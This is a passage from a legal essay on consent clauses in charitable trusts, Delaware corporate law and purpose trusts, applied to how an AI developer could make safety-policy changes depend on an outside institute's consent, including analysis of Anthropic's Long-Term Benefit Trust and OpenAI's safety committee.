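A consent-holder could not have prevented the court from acting, since a donor generally cannot contract out of deviation or cy-près. But with a right to be heard and money for her own experts, she could have tested the foundation's accounts and pressed for a smaller change, such as allowing loans while leaving the collection in Merion. She could also have agreed to such a change herself before the foundation ran out of money.

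### Changing a charitable trust without a court

A trustee who cannot persuade a court to change a charitable trust might try to decant it, as trustees do with family trusts. The uniform decanting act does not allow this for a wholly charitable trust. A trustee may decant a trust that benefits both people and charity, but may not reduce the charitable interest or alter its purpose or conditions. The attorney general must receive notice if the terms do not name the charity that will benefit, and can also object if the trustee wants to move the new trust to another state's law.

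Some states have their own decanting statutes, and these may be less clear. The Fund for the Encouragement of Self Reliance was a charitable trust in Nevada with several trustees. One of them, Thu-Le Doan, asked a court to move half of its property into a new trust with the same purpose and Doan as sole trustee. The other trustees objected, but the trial judge approved the transfer under a statute that lets "a trustee" with discretion over payments decant. In *Phung v. Doan* (2019), the Supreme Court of Nevada reversed that order. The trust document gave discretion to the "trustees", and trustees who hold a power together must use it unanimously unless the document or a statute provides otherwise. The court left open whether the decanting statute applied to charitable trusts. In a companion case, the Supreme Court of Nevada (2019) ruled the same way on a scholarship fund that Doan had tried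 to divide.

The Nevada trust had no special consent clause, but any one trustee could block the transfer because the law required all of them to agree. A co-trustee can also sue over a breach, even under the old rule that bars donors from suing. A drafter can secure both advantages by making the consent-holder a co-trustee whose only power is to approve or refuse changes. The consent-holder would then take on a trustee's duties, so some suitable people may decline.

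England and Wales have a specific rule for outsiders who hold rights under a charity's terms. Section 280A of the Charities Act 2011, which Parliament added in 2022, has since March 2024 let the trustees of an unincorporated charity, such as a charitable trust, amend its terms by resolution. Some amendments also need approval from the regulator, the Charity Commission. These include a change of purpose and a change that affects a right given directly to a named person or the holder of a named office. A right to appoint a trustee is a typical example, and a right to refuse amendments would presumably count too. The trustees do not need approval on this ground if the outsider agrees, has died or no longer exists.

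Under that rule, trustees cannot ignore a consent-holder's objection, but they can ask the Commission to approve the change anyway. This is a reasonable compromise for a charity that may last for centuries, because a regulator can override an unreasonable refusal. English law may not let a settlor give the outsider the last word. The rule about death also makes an individual a poor choice of consent-holder, since the protection ends when she dies. An organisation, or the holder of a continuing office, will last longer.

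### Donor, rival or public official

The donor knows best what she meant, and a charity that hopes for another gift will listen to her. But she will die, and her heirs may not care about the gift or may have no right to sue. If she keeps too much control, she may lose her tax deduction. Under section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, once a trust is twenty-one years old, a term returning the property to the donor's family no longer prevents a court from using cy-près instead. The section does not put this limit on a gift-over to another charity, so a gift-over is the better choice for a long-lived trust.

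A rival institution lasts as long as the charity it watches and understands the work. Hillsdale had both advantages, but its involvement was also the reason the dispute ended with the money being divided. A rival may be too eager to find a breach and too willing to drop its objection in exchange for money. Most of these problems can be avoided by having one institution judge compliance and a different one benefit from a breach.

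There is always an attorney general with the right to sue, at no cost to the donor. But he has many other charities to watch and may not hear of a breach, as in the Hardts' case. He may also settle for less than the donor wanted, as in Smithers's. He can also have a conflict of interest. Two contributors to a University of Georgia professorship alleged that a director had improperly given the post to an unqualified friend, and they pointed out that the attorney general also represented the university's governing board. The court held that this conflict did not give them a right to sue, because the state could appoint a special lawyer instead (decision reprinted by CALI). An attorney general is a good person to notify and a useful last resort, but if a donor depends on him alone, a breach may go unchallenged.

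The safest arrangement gives these jobs to different people. For her scholarships, Marsh could choose a nurses' association to hold the power of consent and a hospital charity to receive the gift-over:

> 1. The college and the nurses' association hold this fund in trust for nursing scholarships. The association's only powers as trustee are to consent or refuse consent to changes, and to enforce these terms.
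> 2. The college may change these terms, or ask a court to change them, only after sending the association the full text and its reasons. A change without a court order has no effect unless the association has first consented in writing.
> 3. Every two years an auditor chosen by the association must report to it on how the college has used the fund. The fund pays for the audit.
> 4. If the college uses the fund for anything else and does not repay the money within ninety days of the association's written demand, the balance passes to the hospital charity for nursing scholarships.
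> 5. The association may not receive any part of the fund, in a settlement or otherwise, except its reasonable costs.
> 6. A settlement that changes these terms has no effect until a court approves it, after notice to the attorney general.

The association does not stand to receive the money, so the college cannot buy it off as easily as the University of Missouri bought off Hillsdale. The hospital charity does have a financial reason to watch the college, but it receives the money only if the college fails to repay what it misspent, and must then use it for the same scholarships. The court's role in the last paragraph protects against a similar bargain between the college and the hospital charity. If nursing scholarships become pointless, perhaps because the state makes the training free, the association can agree to a related use without a lawsuit. If it unreasonably refuses, the college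 can still ask a court for cy-près.

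## Choosing a legal instrument for an AI developer's consent clause

The nurses' association can block a change to Marsh's scholarship fund because it is a trustee of the money. An AI developer that publishes the sentence "We will change this safety policy only with the institute's consent" gives the institute no comparable power. The institute holds no property under the policy and has signed no agreement with the company, so the company could delete the sentence at any time.

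### Why a published sentence may bind nobody

For a company's promise to become a contract, someone has to accept it and usually has to give something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A policy on a website normally has neither acceptance nor consideration.

Even a policy that has become part of a contract may not last. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy unless something materially affected its business plan. It withdrew the policy in 1992, after the managers had worked under it for years. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end such an open-ended policy after a reasonable time and on reasonable notice, even though the stated condition had not occurred.

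If the institute had hired staff because of the published sentence, it could argue that the company must keep a promise on which the institute reasonably relied. A court that agreed would be more likely to award the institute its staffing costs than a permanent veto.

Other laws help a little. Consumer law can punish a company for misdescribing its policy, but not for changing it openly. A 2025 California statute requires the largest developers to follow the safety framework they publish. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within thirty days. This notifies the public after the change but gives no outsider a say in it.

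### A contract with the institute

The developer could instead sign a contract that bars it from changing the policy without the institute's written consent. Because the contract creates the duty, the institute's rights depend on whether it signs. If the developer makes the promise to its cloud supplier and the contract only names the institute as the body that must agree, the institute may still be able to sue, since American courts often let intended beneficiaries enforce contracts between other people. But the supplier and the developer could generally cancel the clause until the institute had relied on it, sued on it or accepted it at their request. If the institute signs too, nobody can amend the contract without its agreement, unless the contract provides otherwise.

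The institute also has to give something in return. A promise to review each proposal within thirty days and keep the developer's secrets would probably be enough, because courts rarely ask whether a bargain is equal. The contract should state how long it lasts, since courts often let either side end an open-ended contract on reasonable notice.

Only the institute can release the developer from the contract, but it could accept money to do so. Hillsdale College gave up its oversight of the Missouri professorships for almost $4.7 million, and a leading AI developer could offer far more. A term forbidding the institute to sell its veto would not help much, because the two parties could agree to delete it too. The institute needs a duty to someone outside the contract, such as a charity's duty to pursue its purposes.

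If the developer broke the contract, the institute could sue, but it might recover almost nothing because it would have lost little money. It would need an injunction or an order of specific performance, which requires a party to do what the contract says. Delaware judges can grant these when the terms are clear, the claimant has kept its side of the contract and money would be an inadequate remedy. The contract can help by stating that both sides agree a breach would cause harm that money cannot repair. A judge could readily declare that the old policy still applies and forbid a release that breaks it. Ordering a company to carry out a safety test well is harder, because the judge would have to supervise technical work.

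In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms adopt a "windfall clause", a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits. As with a consent clause, a firm would bind itself before it knew how much it would have to give up. However, a court can order a payment more easily than it can oversee a safety policy.

### How far a contract can bind the board

A Delaware company has broad power to make contracts, but a promise about how its board will decide raises a problem under section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute. Under that section, the board manages the company or directs its management, except as the statute or the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. A consent clause in an ordinary contract takes away some of the board's power without going through the charter.

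The leading case concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company. In 2014, the day before the bank went public, its founder, Ken Moelis, obtained an agreement that the board would not take eighteen kinds of action without his prior written consent. These included adopting a budget, appointing senior officers, entering a major new business and amending the charter. He also gained rights over who sat on the board. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

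In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, struck down the consent requirements. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Court of Chancery Imposes Limits on Internal Governance Arrangements* (2024) describes the court's two-step test, which asks whether the agreement is an internal governance arrangement, and then whether it substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own judgement. Mayer Brown (2024) notes that an ordinary commercial contract passes at the first step because section 141(a) does not apply to it. The judge wrote that "the Board is not really a board" when it has eighteen consents to obtain, and found that the founder's agreement failed both steps.

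It is unclear whether the court would have upheld a safety institute's contract. The court considered seven factors, including whether the other party had a role inside the company, whether the contract contained a real commercial exchange, and how long it lasted. The institute is an outsider, which would help the developer defend the contract. But a long agreement that involves little commercial exchange and mainly restricts the board looks more like governance. A supplier of computing power that demanded the same clause as a condition of a large order would have a better argument that its contract was commercial.

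The veto would cover one subject rather than eighteen, but a court might still strike it down. In a 1998 case, Delaware's Supreme Court invalidated a term that stopped newly elected directors from cancelling a takeover defence for six months. The term limited the board in only one respect, but the court considered the sale of the company too important a matter to restrict. A safety policy can determine whether a developer may release its main product, so a shareholder could make a similar argument against the veto.

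The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the court did not decide whether the founder's rights violated section 141(a). The court held that any violation made the rights voidable, not void, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. The claim therefore failed for delay, because the fund that brought it had sued nine years after the company disclosed the agreement and six years after the comparable time limit had passed.

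In May the court applied the same reasoning to another company's agreement. Ervine (2026), in *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis*, reports that the shareholder also challenged how the consent rights worked in practice. That challenge failed because the complaint did not allege that anyone had ever used them.

Together these rulings make a consent contract safer, but mainly once it has been in place for a while. If the institute's contract conflicted with section 141(a), it would still take effect, but a shareholder could ask a court to set it aside in the first few years. A shareholder might also wait until the institute refused consent and then challenge the refusal.

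### Section 122(18) and the outsider without shares

Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) in 2024, before the Moelis appeal was decided. The section lets a company make such agreements despite section 141(a). It does not apply to lawsuits that were already under way, so the courts decided Moelis without it.

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company agree by contract to obtain the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking specified actions. The company must make the contract with a current or prospective shareholder, or with a beneficial owner of its shares, "in its or their capacity as such". The required consent can come from someone else, because the persons or bodies may include directors and shareholders but are not limited to those groups.

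An institute without shares can therefore hold the veto, but it cannot be the only other party to the contract. If a friendly investor signs and the institute does not, the investor and the company can probably remove the veto later. The institute could make its own contract with the company under the general power to contract in section 122(13), but that paragraph does not protect the contract against section 141(a).

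The drafter has two ways around this. The institute can sign the investor's contract as an additional party, with a term that nobody may amend the contract without the institute's agreement, or it can buy a share and sign as a shareholder. Buying a share is probably safer, because the statute's wording then covers the institute. The contract should link the veto to the share purchase, because a company that gave the institute a veto purely as a technical adviser might not be dealing with the institute "in its capacity" as a shareholder.

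The board decides the minimum consideration, which can include persuading a shareholder to act or refrain from acting. A policy that the board adopts alone is not a contract, so section 122(18) does not cover the published sentence. The contract cannot be enforced where it contradicts the charter, so the veto should extend to charter amendments. Otherwise, the company could escape the contract by amending the charter to contradict it. The law governing the contract determines the remedies the company faces for a breach, so the drafter should choose that law and mention injunctions expressly.

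Section 122(18) does not settle whether the directors were right to sign the contract, or how they must behave under it. Worried directors will often ask for a fiduciary-out, a term that lets them ignore the veto when their duties require it. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, quotes one from a settlement. Goosehead's founders and some early owners held consent rights as long as they kept at least a tenth of the shares. After the company appointed the founders' thirty-year-old son chief financial officer in 2022, the share price fell by more than 21% in a day, and a shareholder sued.

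Under the settlement, Goosehead's board can act without consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it. It must normally give the holders notice and a hearing first. Laster considered this a tight standard, because the holders can ask a judge whether the board's view was reasonable.

In a safety contract, a fiduciary-out, which lets directors depart from the contract when their duties require it, could defeat the institute's veto. When a competitor is about to release a stronger model, directors may sincerely believe that their duties require them to loosen the policy, just when the institute's refusal matters most. If the directors insist on a fiduciary-out, the contract can limit it to a short list of cases, such as a change ordered by a regulator, and exclude commercial pressure. The contract can also delay any release until a judge has heard the institute's objection.

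### A veto in the charter

Putting the consent clause in the charter avoids most of these difficulties. Under section 141(a), once the charter limits the board, the board's powers are exercised "to such extent and by such person or persons" as the charter provides. This wording does not require the person to own shares, so a charter could name the institute directly.

Laster concludes from the Moelis appeal that a charter can require consent for detailed decisions as well as major ones. He also thinks that no core area of board power seems to be exempt, and that the consent-holder apparently need not take on a director's duties. But Laster was the judge whom the Supreme Court reversed in that appeal, and some of his conclusions rest on arguments that the Court heard and did not adopt. All the consent-holders in these cases also owned shares, so giving an outsider a veto would go a step further.

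An outside institute may also struggle to enforce a consent clause in the charter. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract among the company and its shareholders, and might rule that the institute has no right to sue. The developer could avoid this problem by issuing the institute a single share that pays no dividend and votes only on changes to the safety policy. Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a company create a class of stock with whatever special voting powers its charter states.

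The company must create the share correctly. In the late 1980s STAAR Surgical gave its chief executive preferred shares with extra votes because he had guaranteed its debts. The charter did not let the board attach voting rights to such shares, and the board never formally adopted the document that defined them. He lost the votes, and later he also lost the ordinary shares he had received by converting the preferred ones. Laster thinks both results would be different now because of the Moelis appeal, but the institute should not have to rely on that.

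A developer that already has investors needs a board resolution and approval from a majority of its voting shares to add the veto to its charter, unless the charter already lets the board create special shares on its own. That majority is easiest to get while the founders still control the company.

Shareholders and directors can amend a Delaware charter, a merger can replace it, and the legislature can alter the statute behind it. A company cannot forbid amendment, but it can require a supermajority or the approval of one class of shares, which in practice gives that class a veto. The special share therefore needs a vote on any change to its own rights.

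The institute also needs a vote on mergers. In 1936 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let a company cancel unpaid dividends on its preferred shares by amending its charter. In 1940 the court let another company cancel such dividends through a merger, because each section of the statute stands on its own. This resembles decanting, where a trustee escapes the limits on one power by using another. The charter should require the institute's vote before the company removes the institute's rights "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", wording the court has since enforced, or moves to another state.

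The holder of a veto share can give up the veto by voting to remove it or by surrendering the share. A trust protector is usually a fiduciary, but the shareholder may owe nobody a duty to refuse bad changes unless the charter adds one. The charter should at least forbid the holder to sell the share, and should provide for a successor if the holder ceases to exist.

If the company changed its policy without the required vote, the institute could ask the Court of Chancery to annul the change and forbid anyone to act on it. The institute should sue at once, because the change would probably be voidable rather than void, and delay could then defeat the claim. In trust law, by contrast, a change made without the required consent is generally void, and delay cannot cure it. Under the appeal decision in Moelis, an act is voidable if the company had a lawful way to reach the same result, and this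 company could have obtained consent. The opinion also lists acts that a charter specifically prohibits as void, so the institute could argue that the change was void, but it should not rely on that argument.

Adding the word "void" to the clause may not help much. That word mattered greatly in a 2018 case about another kind of Delaware company, but Laster notes that the legislature has since changed the law so that a contract can no longer make an act incurably void. A waiting period before any change takes effect gives better protection, since a developer can release a model in an afternoon.

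### Outsiders in a nonprofit's articles

Nonprofit law makes it easier to give a consent right to an outsider without shares. The Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act of 1987, a model statute that many states have followed, allows a nonprofit's articles to require a specified person's written approval for amendments to the articles or bylaws. The requirement cannot be removed without that person's approval. California has a similar rule for bylaws. But unless the document provides otherwise, the California requirement lapses if the person dies, ceases to exist, or fails to answer notice of a specific proposal in time. A drafter who wants silence to count as refusal has to say so in the document.

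Delaware has no such specific rule, but its nonprofits are formed under the same statute as its business corporations and can use the same charter powers. A nonprofit can therefore make the institute a member of a special class whose vote is required for an amendment.

These rules protect the nonprofit's own documents. If the nonprofit controls an AI developer, its articles also have to cover the developer's safety policy, for example by barring the nonprofit from using its votes or board appointments to allow a change in that policy without the institute's approval. The institute could then sue the nonprofit, and a judge could order the nonprofit to use its control over the developer. If the nonprofit later sold its controlling stake, the veto would have little effect, so the articles should require the institute's approval for that sale too.

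### A foundation with one per cent

Some European companies already use a veto share to stop their owners from breaking a promise. Ecosia, a Berlin-based search engine, spends its profits on planting trees and other climate work. In 2018 its founder, Christian Kroll, and his co-owner gave up the right to sell the company or take profits out of it. To make this last, they transferred a small stake to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes a model it calls steward-ownership. Under this model, people who work in the company hold about 99% of the votes, and the foundation holds the other 1% with a veto over a sale or a change to the ownership rules.

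The foundation does not run the company and has no claim on its profits, so it gains nothing by agreeing to a sale. It holds a share because German lawyers generally think a limited company's articles cannot make amendments depend on the consent of a non-member. A small share is enough to make the foundation a member, and the owners give up almost nothing by granting it.

An AI developer could copy this structure, but whoever held the veto would have a harder job. The foundation has to recognise a sale or a payment of profits, which are rare and usually obvious. An institute with a veto over a safety policy may have to judge technical revisions several times a year, under pressure, while the company holds most of the evidence. It would need staff, access and a budget that the foundation does not need.

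### A purpose trust to hold the veto

A contract or special share leaves the institute free to sell its consent or lose interest. A purpose trust can reduce that risk by requiring a trustee to hold the veto for a stated purpose. The trust does not by itself bind the developer, because it governs only its own property, which here would be the special share or the contractual right. The trustee would vote the share or refuse consent as the trust document directs.

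Trust law traditionally rejected most noncharitable trusts without a beneficiary, since nobody could enforce them. Delaware allows them under section 3556 of its trust code if their purpose is attainable. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) reports that such trusts have become popular for keeping a business under long-term stewardship. Anthropic's trust for choosing directors is a related arrangement.

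The trust document can appoint an enforcer to see that the trustee follows the trust's purpose. If there is no enforcer, or the last one can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Under the current statute, which CounselStack reprints, the enforcer is a fiduciary unless the trust document provides otherwise. If the developer changed its policy without consent, the trustee could sue it. If the trustee did nothing, the enforcer could ask the court to replace the trustee or order it to sue.

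The statute lets the trust document give the enforcer exclusive standing, meaning that nobody else can go to court to enforce the trust. This prevents nuisance lawsuits but leaves nobody to object if the developer wins the enforcer over, so it is better to give a second, unconnected body the same right. The statute also lets anyone with more than a general public interest in the trust's purpose ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. A developer could claim such an interest, so the document should deny the developer that right.

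A drafter must also prevent the parties from rewriting the trust. Section 3342, reprinted in Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025), lets the living settlors, serving fiduciaries and beneficiaries together modify an irrevocable trust by written agreement, unless its terms expressly exclude this. A purpose trust may have no beneficiaries, so the statute instead requires each serving enforcer's written consent or written non-objection. Without that exclusion, a developer that created the trust could remove the veto with the agreement of the trustee and the enforcer.

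The drafter can now exclude Delaware's section 3342 by naming it in the trust instrument. The version in Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) applied even if the trust prohibited amendment. The exclusion should also cover decanting and the settlement agreements that section 3338 allows.

Delaware law is also unusually flexible about changes by a court. Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023) sets out the Court of Chancery's power to modify or end a purpose trust, which applies unless the trust provides otherwise. The trust's creator may therefore be able to limit this power, whereas a charitable donor generally cannot exclude cy-près, the equivalent power over charitable gifts. Excluding the court's power completely would be unwise for a policy about a technology that changes every few months. A sensible document would let the court replace the trustee or update the purpose, but not abolish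 the need for independent consent.

The trust's independence depends on its funding and appointments as much as on its wording. The trust needs enough property of its own to pay its advisers and lawyers, and the developer should not be able to choose or dismiss the trustee. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) explains that in 2026 Delaware extended its law on resigning from trust offices to people who hold a power to appoint or remove fiduciaries. The trust document should therefore provide for successors to the trustee, the enforcer, and whoever appoints the trustee.

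### A gift with terms attached

A donor could also attach a consent clause to a gift. Most developers are businesses that take investment, not donations, so the gift would usually have to go to a nonprofit that controls or funds the developer. The terms bind the nonprofit's use of the gift. They affect the developer only if the nonprofit promises to use its control to enforce them, or to attach the same condition whenever it funds the developer.

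As with Marsh's scholarships, the donor or a court can release the condition, and the donor may be unable to sue unless the terms allow it.

A court would most naturally order the nonprofit to restore the money or carry out any gift-over, but neither would bring back the developer's old policy. Either order would also put a price on breaking the promise, and $50 million is a small one for a company that spends billions on computing.

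A gift is more useful for funding another instrument. A donor could give a nonprofit the money to buy a special share, or make a grant that serves as consideration for a contract.

### Combining the instruments

A developer can combine these instruments because they do different jobs. A special share in the charter is probably the best source of the duty to obtain consent, because it binds future boards and gives its holder clear standing to sue. A purpose trust is a better holder than an institute that can sell its veto, provided that someone outside the developer appoints the trustee. A contract should also cover what a charter handles badly, such as access to test results, deadlines, secrecy and payment.

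If a developer cannot yet win a shareholder vote, the best substitute is a section 122(18) contract with an institute that buys one share. The contract can take effect as soon as the board signs it.

| Instrument | What creates the duty | Who can release it | Who can sue | Likely court order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy alone | Usually nothing | The developer | Usually nobody over the missing consent | None over the missing consent | The developer can delete the sentence |
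| Contract with the outsider | The developer's promise, in exchange for something | The outsider, perhaps for money | The outsider, if it signed | Keep the old policy in force; no release that breaks it | Conflict with the board's authority unless section 122(18) applies |
| Charter term with a special share | The charter | The shareholder with the veto, by its vote | That shareholder | Annul the change and forbid anyone to act on it | Needs shareholder support; the holder may owe no duty to refuse |
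| Nonprofit's articles | The articles, under the state's nonprofit law | The named outsider | Probably the outsider, more safely if it is also a member | Make the nonprofit use its control | Protects the nonprofit's documents, so it must reach down to the developer |
| Purpose trust | The share or contract that the trust holds; the trust document binds the trustee | The settlor, trustee and enforcer together, unless the document prevents it | The trustee against the developer; the enforcer against the trustee | Enforce the veto, or replace the trustee | Needs property, money and independent appointments |
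| Restricted gift | The terms of the gift | The donor, or a court | The attorney general; others if the terms allow | Restore the money or pass it to another charity | Reaches the developer only through the nonprofit |

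## Consent rights in the arrangements of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has a purpose trust that holds a special share created by its charter. The share is designed for choosing directors and gives the trust no veto over the safety policy. OpenAI has no such trust, but in October 2025 it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a committee of its controlling nonprofit could intervene on safety. Both arrangements raise the same questions as Helen Marsh's trust: whose consent is needed, for which changes, and how someone could avoid asking for it.

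### What Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and later amended, describes an unusual division of votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no vote on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. None of these three classes has a claim on profits. The public bought Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9% of the general vote.

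*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that the general vote, which the founders control, elects three. Filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own authority, one short of a majority.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's account of the charter as it stood before the listing, reports that Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under that charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The vacancy had a milder version of the effect in the X family's case, where the trustees could ignore the veto while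 nobody held the protector's office.

The trust is in a similar position to J. Michael Ponder, who could remove Robert McLean's trustees but had no say over what they spent. If the board loosened the safety policy, the trust could not stop the change from taking effect. It could replace Anthropic's directors and hope that the new majority restored the old text, but the company might release a model in the meantime.

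The trust's power to dismiss directors still has some influence over what they do. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the board to make the important decisions, and that accountability to the trust would give most directors a reason to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns. A director who expects the trust to object may never propose loosening the safety policy. But replacing four directors is a drastic response to a single amendment, and trustees may let several small changes pass before they think it is justified.

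The trust also has a right to notice. According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the listing required the company to warn the trust in advance of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. The warning gives the trustees time to talk to the directors or replace them, but the action can go ahead if the trustees do nothing.

That charter contained one true consent right. Nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the agreement of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. The trust had no comparable veto over the rules on testing and releasing models.

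### Who the trustees are, and who can hold them to account

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Serving trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, adds that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. John Morley also co-wrote the guide to directed trusts on which much of the discussion of American law above relies.

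In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the company's mission, or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Turnover has since weakened the concern about independence. Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still serving in October 2026.

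His colleagues then were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This criticism would matter more if the trust had a veto. The trustees now pick directors, which mainly requires judging people well, but they would also need technical staff to approve changes to a test for biological weapons.

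Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can request whatever information is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold some information, such as confidential customer information, or refuse requests that would clearly take unreasonable expense or effort. A consent-holder for a safety policy would need at least this much access, with fewer exceptions.

Enforcement is weaker. The trust agreement authorises enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. These parties might well sue if the trustees were too strict, but they have much less reason to object if the trustees were too lenient. A purpose trust that held a veto over safety rules would need an enforcer with reason to object to leniency.

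### How Anthropic changes its safety policy

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. The board had to ask for the trustees' views but could approve a change even if they objected. Anthropic also promised to publish each new version before it took effect.

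In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's earlier promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, even if it had to stop alone. Anthropic argued that one developer's pause would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Under the 2025 rule, the trustees had no power to refuse the change.

A consent-holder with the narrow role would probably have had to agree to the change, because a reasonable and properly informed board could accept the argument about competitors. With the wider role, she could have asked whether the promise was worth keeping anyway, or refused until the company offered something in its place. A developer that wants protection against changes made under competitive pressure therefore needs a clause that clearly gives the wider role.

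The newer policy appears to give the trust a small consent right over the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports. This stops the company from picking a lenient reviewer, but the policy that reviewers judge the company against does not need their approval.

Other accounts also describe the trust's role as advice rather than consent. Announcing a new trustee in January, Anthropic (2026) said the trust selects directors and advises the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's October registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. A veto over the safety policy would be hard to reconcile with that denial.

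### How the trust can lose its powers

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree.
- The trustees and the directors could agree, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees.

They called the last route a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The supermajority it required grew over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of an older charter, reports that one version required 85% of the voting power, starting a year after the trust's final phase-in date.

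By October 2026, loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The inference is plausible. As with decanting, a share can have strong protection in one document while another document allows someone to dissolve its holder.

The listing changed who can use the override. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because changes need substantial agreement from several parties. Both can be right, since a structure that is generally hard to change can still be open to change by one particular combination of people.

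That combination matters because the founders run the company. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. If they wanted to loosen the safety policy and the trust resisted, they and the other founders would already control the Class F share, and would need to win over the employees. This is a little like letting Marsh's bank and its staff vote to abolish David Orr's office. Many employees care about safety and might refuse, so their vote is a real check. But employees usually own stock, and they work for the managers who would be asking for their votes.

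*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the founders' share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. It also expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for ninety days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

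### Readings of the Anthropic structure

AI Lab Watch, an early critic, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Publishing the majorities stockholders needed would have answered part of this objection. The rest concerns the override itself, which the 2023 design let stockholders use even if the trustees had done nothing wrong. This is much like a family's power to dismiss its trust protector without cause.

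Anthropic defended the override by describing the trust as an experiment. It said that such structures are rarely right on the first try, and that it wanted the trust to be hard to undo but still possible to correct. This is a fair reason for an override in the early years, when nobody knew how the trustees would behave. The reason is weaker once a trust has operated for several years, so the rising threshold made sense.

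Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure is a better model than OpenAI's but does not resolve the tension between mission and profit. In June, before the listing, the paper also noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination. The later share classes reduced the danger from outside investors. In the registration statement, Anthropic warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

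Much of the disagreement depends on which threat people have in mind. The present structure protects Anthropic's mission quite well against shareholders who want faster profits, but less well against the founders if they decide that a rule they wrote has become too burdensome. A consent clause for a safety policy has to deal mainly with the second threat, because management proposes the changes.

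### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director. The memorandum also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

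The test used for William Bonardi's sister was what would happen if she did nothing. If OpenAI's committee does nothing, the release goes ahead, so the committee has a power of direction, not a power of consent. This is stronger than a veto in one respect, because the committee can demand a safeguard that nobody has proposed. But it must learn of a problem, decide and give an order before the release, whereas a consent-holder only has to withhold a signature.

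OpenAI's leaders also do not need the committee's approval before they change the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, though the committee could order them to reverse a change. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each proposed change, and the company's leaders decide. Model releases follow the same process. The group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

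That version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A veto over amendments would not cover such an adjustment, because the company would be using the framework, not amending it. Marsh's draft had a similar weakness when another term let her withdraw the house. A consent clause for this policy would also have to cover the adjustment power.

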